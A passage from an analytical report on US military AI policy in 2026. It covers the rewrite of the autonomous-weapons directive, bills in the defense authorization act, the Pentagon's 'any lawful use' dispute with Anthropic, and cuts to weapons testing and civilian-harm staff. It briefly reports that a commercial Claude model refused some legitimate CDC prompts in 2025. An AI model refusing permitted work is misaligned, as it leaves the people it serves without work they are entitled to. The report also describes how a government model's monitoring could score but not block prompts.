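NSPM-11 is a firmer basis for concern, because in it Trump names the directive and sets a 90-day deadline, about 3 September, for updating it. Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth about that deadline on 12 June. He writes that the directive currently makes sure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and can stop. He argues that weaker checks would make accidents more likely, and that an accident that killed allied soldiers or local civilians could lead a host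 country to close its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary would then, in his view, have a reason to cause such accidents by tampering with systems that the Pentagon had fielded in a hurry.

Gallego asked six sets of questions and wanted answers by 26 June. Among other things, he asked whether the department had assessed that threat and how often it briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. When NOTUS spoke to him the following week, he had not heard back.

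Gallego says in his letter that an update which significantly cut safeguards would be dangerous, and that 90 days may be too short to find out. He does not say that the requirement of human judgment has been removed. His evidence about the direction of the rewrite is weaker. He quotes the president's wish to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but this is a general aim of the order and does not specify which parts of the directive to cut. The order also requires reliable and controllable AI, so an official could use it to defend the existing checks as easily as to attack them.

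There is a reasonable case for updating the policy. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. Just Security calls for clearer definitions and gives an example that the present text does not settle. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review if hunting the tanks down one by one still counts as attacking the group that an operator selected. Otherwise, it is an autonomous weapon.

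Officials could therefore loosen the policy a great deal without changing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". They could widen "specific target group" to include every armoured vehicle in a district, add a fifth exemption, or require two officials instead of three to approve a weapon. The directive also reproduces the five AI ethics principles, including the "equitable" one that Hegseth attacked at Starbase, and applies them to weapons. A reader of the new version would need to compare all of these passages with the old ones, because searching only for "human judgment" would miss most of what matters.

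Horowitz is less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he and his colleagues wrote the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. His lack of alarm about someone else changing the document is significant because he worked on it. He would still like Congress to act, and called a law putting people at the centre of decisions to use force "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference".

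By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no credible public report that the department had issued the new directive. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security discussed it. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a text and not published it, although it cleared the 2023 version for public release. If it has made a change, the defense committees should have received a briefing within 30 days. Public evidence does not yet show whether the department rewrote the policy or, if it did, whether the changes strengthened or weakened it.

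Meanwhile the department is setting up Autonomous Warfare Command, which will buy and use these weapons. On 30 November the officials responsible for setting it up gave themselves until 4 December to send the forces guidance on implementing the plan, and until the end of that month to consult Congress about new purchasing powers. Vincent reports that the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned systems on a large scale. Under the current directive, each new type of non-exempt autonomous weapon in that programme would need two rounds of senior approval, so the command's leaders have a strong interest in what the next version requires.

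### What Congress did

Lawmakers tried to settle the question through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft, finished on 10 June, would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, secured a provision to that effect so that people would keep authority over lethal force.

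According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate text would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that they receive enough data to monitor it. The military would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It would give a large role in checking reliability to a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

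NOTUS objects that the bill still does not explain what human judgment would look like. The objection is largely right, because nearly everything on the list describes the machine or its records. An operator would have the means to intervene, and investigators would have records to examine afterwards, but the bill sets no minimum for what the operator must know or how much time he must have. Those omissions matter most when software proposes targets quickly. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) welcomes the Senate's efforts but also finds important gaps in the protection of civilians.

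The draft may be more valuable for writing the existing senior review into law, which would put it beyond the reach of the Barrier Removal Board. The idea also has support beyond the critics. The text mostly follows a bill that two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Three other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin, introduced their own bills.

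The House committee's version would direct the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but it gives fewer details and leaves more for the department to decide. Members approved it on 5 June, the day Trump signed his order, so if it became law it would add little to what the president had already told Hegseth to do.

A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, appears to go further. Sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, it would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" weakens this considerably, because a weapon that picks its own targets while an operator watches would arguably meet the requirement. The bill is stricter about decision support. For the first five years, commanders would have to verify every AI-generated target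 with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*. Missile defence would be exempt.

The defense bill then ran into disputes unrelated to AI. On 14 July, Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version to protest the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) adds that the House had arranged to attach a voter identification measure that was already stuck in the Senate.

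In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to include limits on military AI in the bill. There was no sign of a final law in early December. That is not unusually late, since Trump signed the previous year's act on 18 December. Until Congress puts the standard into law, the department can change it by reissuing its own directive, though it must brief the defense committees within 30 days.

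## "Any lawful use" and the loss of company restrictions

The department can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it could not change the limits that AI companies placed on their products. Some of those limits overlapped with the directive. In January, Hegseth tried to remove the companies' limits by ordering officials to write "any lawful use" into every AI contract. The resulting dispute with Anthropic was still in court in late November.

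### What the term replaced

AI companies normally sell access to a model under a usage policy that lists what the customer agrees not to do. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google had a similar ban on weapons and surveillance until 2025, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An "any lawful use" clause replaces such limits, but it doesn't make illegal uses legal. Defense One reads it to mean that a use of AI has to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general.

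A usage policy is one way to restrict a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and has customers agree to the policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, had less protection. Its monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The limits on military use were "purely contractual", and Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the military did with the model.

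### The dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials did not treat those limits as a security risk while they were in force, and during that time the department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

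In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave different reasons for the two limits. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds, writing that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. He added that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense and that Anthropic had offered to help with research on making them reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

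Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory because they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

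Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth directed the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI announced its own agreement that night. The United States began striking Iran a day later, and The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in the strikes despite the ban. Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

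Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, one designation rests on a defense procurement statute and the other on a federal procurement provision in a 2018 supply chain security act. The California court heard the case about the defense statute. It provisionally blocked that designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them, violating the First Amendment, and had not given the company due process before acting.

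The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case about the 2018 act, took the opposite view. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion, saying it was reluctant to manage the department's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority also found Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution. The rulings therefore conflict only partly because the courts applied different laws, since they also disagreed about the Constitution.

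On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would grant the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court reverses the ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act. The litigation is about how the government punished a vendor, and it will not settle whether "any lawful use" is a safe term. Even the California judge, who called the broad measures "illegal and baseless", said the department was free to choose its AI vendor.

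### The argument that protection has fallen

The critics' argument has four steps:

1. The law does not clearly forbid some dangerous military uses of AI.
2. Company terms forbade some of those uses.
3. The Pentagon has removed those terms.
4. So civilians and Americans' privacy have less protection than before.

In *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues, five scholars of law, politics, ethics and engineering, write that the US government opposes new rules for military AI while telling companies that existing law is enough.

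**The law leaves gaps.** Under humanitarian law, a commander who sent a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a crowded town would break the law whatever the software contract allowed. The ICRC stresses that people, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. But humanitarian law does not expressly ban autonomous weapons, and how much human involvement it requires is unsettled. *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?*, a second article by Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), argues that the law presupposes human judgment, and that complying with it becomes very difficult, perhaps impossible, if nobody weighs the circumstances when a weapon applies force. The Pentagon evidently disagrees, since its directive lets officials approve weapons that work this way.

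The gap in surveillance law is easier to show. Amodei says the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that a capable model could combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, notes that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data. Trump's June order prohibits unlawful domestic surveillance, but that prohibition does not cover buying such data if the purchases are lawful.

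In practice, the executive branch usually decides what is lawful. Toh and Ayoub observe that courts almost never examine the conduct of war, and that Congress often lacks the information and expertise to do so. This makes "any lawful use" a weaker limit than it sounds, although legal oversight was just as limited when Anthropic's restrictions were in force.

**Company terms filled some of the gaps.** This is the weakest part of the argument. The claim is correct on paper, but no public evidence shows that a company's terms ever stopped or changed a US military operation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation and that, to its knowledge, the two limits had not hindered the military's use of Claude. US forces reportedly used the model in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to identify targets in Iran. Neither use would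 have broken Anthropic's limits if people made the decisions to attack. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike on an Iranian school, he said he did not know.

Dorsey and colleagues call the limits "quite minimal". The limits presumably allowed mass surveillance of foreigners, and may have allowed software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups went further. In a court brief that supported neither side, they argued that the military's use of Claude was already illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful. If they are right, the restrictions failed to protect civilians even while in force.

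The Pentagon has offered some evidence that company restrictions could interfere with its work. Michael has said that he found dozens of operational restrictions in AI contracts from the previous administration, including limits on moving satellites and on planning operations that might lead to strikes, according to AI Productivity's *Pentagon CTO Found AI Vendors Could Kill Military Software Mid-Operation*. His account describes contract terms, however, and not an operation that was called off. In the clearest recorded case of interference, which was civilian, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Those refusals came from the model, so a contract clause alone would not have prevented them.

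A restriction can also work without leaving a record, for example if a military lawyer reads the contract and tells planners to drop an idea. The limit on autonomous weapons mostly concerned future uses of Claude. American forces had not yet tried those uses, so the limit could not yet have stopped any.

Critics say the Pentagon removed companies' restrictions on how it uses their AI, and it has certainly tried to. In June, Trump gave the "any lawful use" policy more force with NSPM-11, which includes a rule on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Nguyen and Horowitz connect this rule to the fight with Anthropic. Nguyen also notes that the government wants to bring in several rival suppliers quickly so that it never depends on one, which would make it easier to drop a company that objects.

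But some companies still say their agreements include limits. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In May the Altoona Mirror (2026) reported that a Pentagon supplier, possibly OpenAI, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

OpenAI's wording may not restrict the Pentagon much. According to Dorsey and colleagues, it reportedly says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment, not control, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause rarely applies. If officials loosen the directive, the clause might loosen too. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained a version of OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February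 with a section called "System Oversight", but the government had blacked out the whole section. The documents released so far for Google and xAI have no such section.

Protection has probably fallen, though by less than the critics suggest. The Pentagon's suppliers have lost the right to refuse some uses that the law may permit, but they could seldom tell whether the military respected that right. The greater loss may be that companies are now less willing to speak up. Amodei told the Pentagon that his own product was not good enough for a task that could kill people, and the government responded with sanctions that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found had chilled speech. An engineer at another supplier who finds a similar weakness now has a reason to keep quiet about it.

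### What the refusal says about the Pentagon's plans

Human Rights Watch called the rejection of Anthropic's terms "a clear sign" that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards on weapons development. The rejection is not strong evidence of this, because people often object to someone else restricting them even when they have no plans to do what the restriction forbids. Hegseth's stated objection was to Anthropic having that kind of control. In a post that the Arms Control Association quoted, he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

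The record in California contains another explanation for how harshly he acted. The judge found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government. That is a serious abuse of power, but it does not show that they wanted Claude to control weapons. The Pentagon also signed with OpenAI within hours, although OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's main red lines. Dorsey and colleagues take this as a sign that politics and pique mattered more than the safeguards themselves.

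The department's purchases are better evidence of its plans than its refusal to sign Anthropic's terms. In January it helped launch a $100 million contest for technology that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful entry plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The project shows that the department is interested in using these models close to weapons. It does not show that a language model will choose targets, since translating an order is very different from deciding whom to attack.

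### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best reply is that voters elect a president and Congress, not the head of an AI company, to make military policy. A supplier with a different view of war could use the same power to block a mission that most people support. Amodei (2026) accepts much of this, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

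Many critics also accept that elected government, rather than a company, should set the limits. Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) praises the companies for taking a stand, but Tegmark, the campaign group's chair, says people's safety and rights should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and wants lawmakers to put the red lines into law. Nguyen also says Congress should set the limits. If they are right, this is a good argument against relying on Anthropic, but it does not justify leaving gaps in the law. Officials who say the law is the proper limit have less reason than anyone to object if Congress makes it clearer.

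Former defense officials who joined the dispute mostly wrote about punishment and procurement. Newsday reported that 22 former senior military officials, including past secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, backed Anthropic in court. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), they objected to civilian leaders using national security powers as "retribution" and warned that the forces could lose access to good technology. In April, former senior national security officials called the designation "purely pretextual" but wrote that the department had every right to buy a different product (Society for the Rule of Law, *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War*, 2026). Neither group's case depended on showing that "any lawful use" endangers civilians, so critics should be careful about citing them for that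 claim.

None of the briefs that Lima-Strong and Hendrix describe supported the Pentagon. Nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees, writing for themselves, directly defended the red lines. They said the best current AI systems cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting. Their testimony is stronger evidence on this point than the officers', because they build such systems and their employers compete with Anthropic. Some former defense and intelligence officials also signed a letter asking Congress for clear policies on AI, including its use in domestic surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*.

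### How far the Pentagon depends on its vendors

Toh and Ayoub published their report in March, during the dispute. They worry more about whether the military can examine the inner workings of what vendors sell it than about whether vendors can restrict the military. Most of their evidence predates the January memo, so it concerns an older weakness that faster buying could make worse.

Some of their figures show how quickly a few companies have grown. Between 2016 and 2025, defense revenue typically rose by 54 percent a year at Palantir and by 143 percent a year at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. In 2025 the Army merged 75 contracts with Palantir into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Each company still earned only about $900 million from defense that year, while Lockheed Martin earned $76 billion. But revenue is a poor measure of the military's dependence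 on a company, because a fairly cheap program can be hard to replace if every headquarters uses it. Smaller suppliers also rely on the large ones. Saildrone and Shield AI, which make unmanned boats and drones, use key components from Palantir, and Anthropic supplied Claude to the military through Palantir and Amazon.

The contracts can weaken oversight. Hegseth has told the department to prefer two quick ways of buying software. One is the "other transaction", a flexible agreement free of many ordinary purchasing rules. Spending through these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Under them, vendors don't have to give the government certified cost data and can keep more of the rights to technology that the public paid for. About half go to groups of companies, and the public record does not always show who the members are or how they share the money.

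Toh and Ayoub also cite cases in which the military did not know enough about its own software. In 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed how its contractors applied its responsible AI guidelines. It found that contractors tended to leave out even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the Defense Department was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In September 2025 an Army memo described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others, in which the Army could not control what users saw or did. The Army says it mitigated the problems immediately, and the memo shows that someone inside the Army was checking the system.

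If a few companies control software that troops need in combat, the government has good reason to stop them from switching it off or changing it without permission, as NSPM-11 requires. But officials cannot learn how a model works or when it fails just by banning vendor restrictions. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate for the data it needs to audit commercial systems. They also object that Scale AI, which sells language models to the military, has helped it develop the framework for testing them.

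## Whether testing and civilian protection are being weakened

The right to audit a vendor's model is useful only if the department has people who can do the auditing. It has fewer independent weapons testers than in early 2025 and far fewer staff working to prevent civilian harm, and official records support the critics on both points. But the department made most of these cuts before Hegseth signed the January memo, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the AI policy.

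### What testing an AI system involves

"Testing" in this debate usually covers four activities: test, evaluation, verification and validation. Suppose a company sells the Army software that finds tanks in drone footage. In verification, engineers check that the software meets its specification, for example by marking a vehicle's position to within five metres. In validation, they check whether it helps the soldiers who will use it, which it may not if the specification's writer didn't account for snow. A test produces data, such as the number of tanks the software missed in 500 images. Evaluation means deciding what those data imply for a particular mission.

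The Pentagon separates developmental testing, in which a system's builders look for faults, from operational testing, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. In a passage quoted by The Cipher Brief, Directive 3000.09 requires both for weapons with autonomous functions, along with "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation".

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps has run a useful test of this sort on Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Wilbanks and Chappell say that the objects were tanks and that Maven's accuracy fell to 30 percent in snowfall. The results are at least two years old and concern image recognition rather than the language models the department is now adding. They also do not show how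 many of Maven's mistakes an analyst working with it would have caught.

AI companies mostly compare language models by benchmarking, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes as applying shared tasks and metrics to different models. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counts 8,208 benchmarking studies in 2025, up from 54 in 2022, and finds that only about 2 percent concern defense. Most of those deal with text-based cyberattacks and biosecurity, so a commander can learn little from a new model's published scores about how well it would perform at targeting.

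Replacing AI models frequently makes them harder to test. When programmers change conventional software, they can see which lines changed and retest the parts that depend on them. A new version of a language model may differ throughout, and nobody can tell which abilities have got worse by inspecting its internal numbers, so results for the old version are only a rough guide to the new one. The military may also use the same model to summarise intelligence and to draft strike options, and each use needs a separate test.

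### The arithmetic of a 30-day target

Suppose an evaluator wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.001, the evaluator needs 0.999^*n* to be no more than 0.05, which gives:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

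To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, an evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses on average would still have a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 trials without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials in total.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough is a separate question. If software with that rate had helped select each of the 13,000 targets in Iran, it would have failed about 13 times. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would instead require error rates no higher than those of trained human operators. That standard is easier to apply because no one has to decide how many mistakes are tolerable, but someone still has to measure the operators' error rates.

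Three thousand trials in 30 days is 100 a day. Software working alone on stored images could finish them in hours. Preparation is slower, because people have to collect the images and establish what each one shows. The images must also vary, since 3,000 frames of the same tank are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Testing soldiers who work with the software takes longer. At five minutes per decision, 3,000 decisions take 250 hours, and the evaluator has to repeat the test in snow, in cities and at night to be equally confident about each condition.

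The 30-day target allows for serious testing only if the test cases, operators and evaluators are ready before the model comes out. The number of trained staff therefore matters at least as much as the deadline.

The target is also still mostly an aspiration. A single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey in which no department decision-maker reported getting one in under six months. But the authorization covers the risk a program poses to the network, not whether its answers are right, so a model could wait a year for one and still reach analysts without anyone having measured its accuracy.

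### What the Barrier Removal Board has waived

In January Hegseth included testing and certification among the "blockers" he wanted to eliminate, and told the department to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if it were at war. In remarks published by Air University, he said the department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the memo turns governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception". That fairly describes the Barrier Removal Board's power over non-statutory rules.

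It is much less clear how the board has used this power. Kane and Chaudhry credit the Pentagon with clearing away non-statutory barriers that were "long overdue for removal", but they do not name any requirement that the board waived, and no waiver of a testing rule seems to have become public elsewhere. The lack of a public example proves little, because the memo does not require the board to publish its decisions. For now, the memo supports the claim that the Pentagon allows officials to waive tests, but it is only an inference that they have done so.

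The board cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires, but the services may be able to avoid them by buying a weapon through the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips many of the usual steps and falls outside the test office's formal mandate. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. The office's staff told GAO that the services could use the route this way, but GAO does not report that any service has done so.

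### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress, which gives the office some independence from the services whose weapons it judges.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink on 27 May 2025. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support, expecting to save more than $300 million a year, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to restructure weapons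 testing office, cut personnel*.

The testing office's authorized civilian positions, as listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, about half the May 2025 total. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office started with 82 civilians, while Defense News, reporting on GAO's audit, puts the starting figure at 126. The total understates the loss for AI, because the office eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies while it rebuilt its cyber and space units faster than most of the rest.

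The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of this drop may be a result of the cuts, as critics often say, but GAO found that the office had also removed programs because they had finished testing, merged or ended. The drop of 92 therefore doesn't mean that 92 programs escaped scrutiny.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the department stopped work on a support contract. These officials know the work well, but they also have an interest in getting their colleagues back. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight.

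The two-thirds budget cut is still a proposal. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published in April, shows $348.7 million for operational testing in fiscal 2025, $336.1 million enacted for 2026 and a request for $112.4 million for 2027. In the year after Hegseth's order, Congress kept the budget almost level. Congress also required Hegseth to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, as Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross reminded him in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

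The two Democrats wrote that letter in August partly because the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website by 31 July. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covers the dispute. In March, acting director Carroll Quade had written in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that the office "continued its mission to ensure adequate testing". Outsiders will now find it harder to check that statement.

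### Cuts to civilian harm mitigation

In August 2022 the department adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm and respond to it better. Much of this work would help catch the mistakes people fear from AI targeting. The plan called for independent red teams to question the assumptions behind planned strikes, partly to avoid hitting the wrong target. Special operations forces began training people to recognise their own cognitive biases. The Army was building a data platform to record incidents of civilian harm in a standard form.

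By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives, according to an evaluation by the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog. That month the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed options to eliminate or sharply reduce the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires the department to run. In May the department asked Congress to repeal that law.

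Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as though he had. The Army stopped funding instructors for red team training and the data platform, which was due to open on 1 October 2025. One military command had given up most of its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. Staffing at the center fell from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, a cut of 78 percent, and two defense officials told The Intercept (2026) in July that it had not recovered. Crow and Warren cite press reports that the department has dismantled about 90 percent of the whole mission, but the inspector general gives no such figure.

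The inspector general concluded that the department may not comply with its own civilian harm policy, which the law also requires. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were underway and rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan. The Joint Staff wanted the report to say that the department was still meeting its legal requirements, but offered no further evidence.

Hegseth is not responsible for all of this. Slow hiring had delayed the plan for years, and its steering committee did not assign the plan's actions to specific offices until December 2024. The center's former chief of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" in an interview reported by The Intercept (2026).

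This is probably the best-documented loss of protection in the debate, but it began 11 months before the January memo and had little to do with AI. The two policies matter in combination because the Pentagon is speeding up target selection after losing many of the people who could find out how often it selects the wrong targets.

### What practitioners say about trust and expertise

Joseph Votel, a retired Army general who led US Central Command during Trump's first term, defended the civilian harm offices in an interview with NPR (2025). He said the first Trump administration had started this work during its campaign against the Islamic State, and that heavy civilian casualties can undermine the mission. His argument is as much about winning wars as about law, so supporters of a more lethal military cannot easily dismiss it as idealism.

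Former officials make a similar case for the test office. Some told Air & Space Forces Magazine that faster fielding could weaken independent oversight (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). Another, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, questioned whether the department could still test the AI and autonomous systems it wants. This official feared that the services would take shortcuts and that a lack of testers would delay programs. Such delays could defeat the purpose of the cuts.

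Kane and Chaudhry develop this point furthest. Kane spent nine years on the "lessons learned" program of the US watchdog for Afghanistan reconstruction, and Chaudhry works on national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. They support removing old barriers but complain that the Pentagon has not built anything to replace them, and that the board "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". They list shortages of skilled staff, computing power, usable data and independent evaluation, and slow security approvals.

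The critics' best evidence is about the institutions meant to test and oversee AI. Congress authorized a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a body to oversee AI governance, and by August the department had missed the deadlines for all three. NSPM-11 requires reliable AI but does not fund the work of ensuring reliability or assign it to an office. The Responsible AI office had begun to build better testing processes in the spring, then lost staff to the buyout program and the return-to-office order. The department relies heavily on benchmarks that vendors provide.

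Their argument about trust is less convincing. They argue that operators will bypass a model whose faults are unknown, so hurried testing will slow adoption. This is plausible, but they give no example of an American unit rejecting an AI tool for this reason. They also have the opposite worry, that fluent answers will make operators trust models too much. They cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Those scores are a reason to test models, but they do not predict how often a newer model, connected to military databases, would invent a target.

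They would let new models onto networks with provisional security approval, but university and federally funded laboratories would independently check each new version's accuracy by comparing it with human analysts on classified data. The limits Allison McManus of the Center for American Progress wants in the defense bill are also meant to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations.

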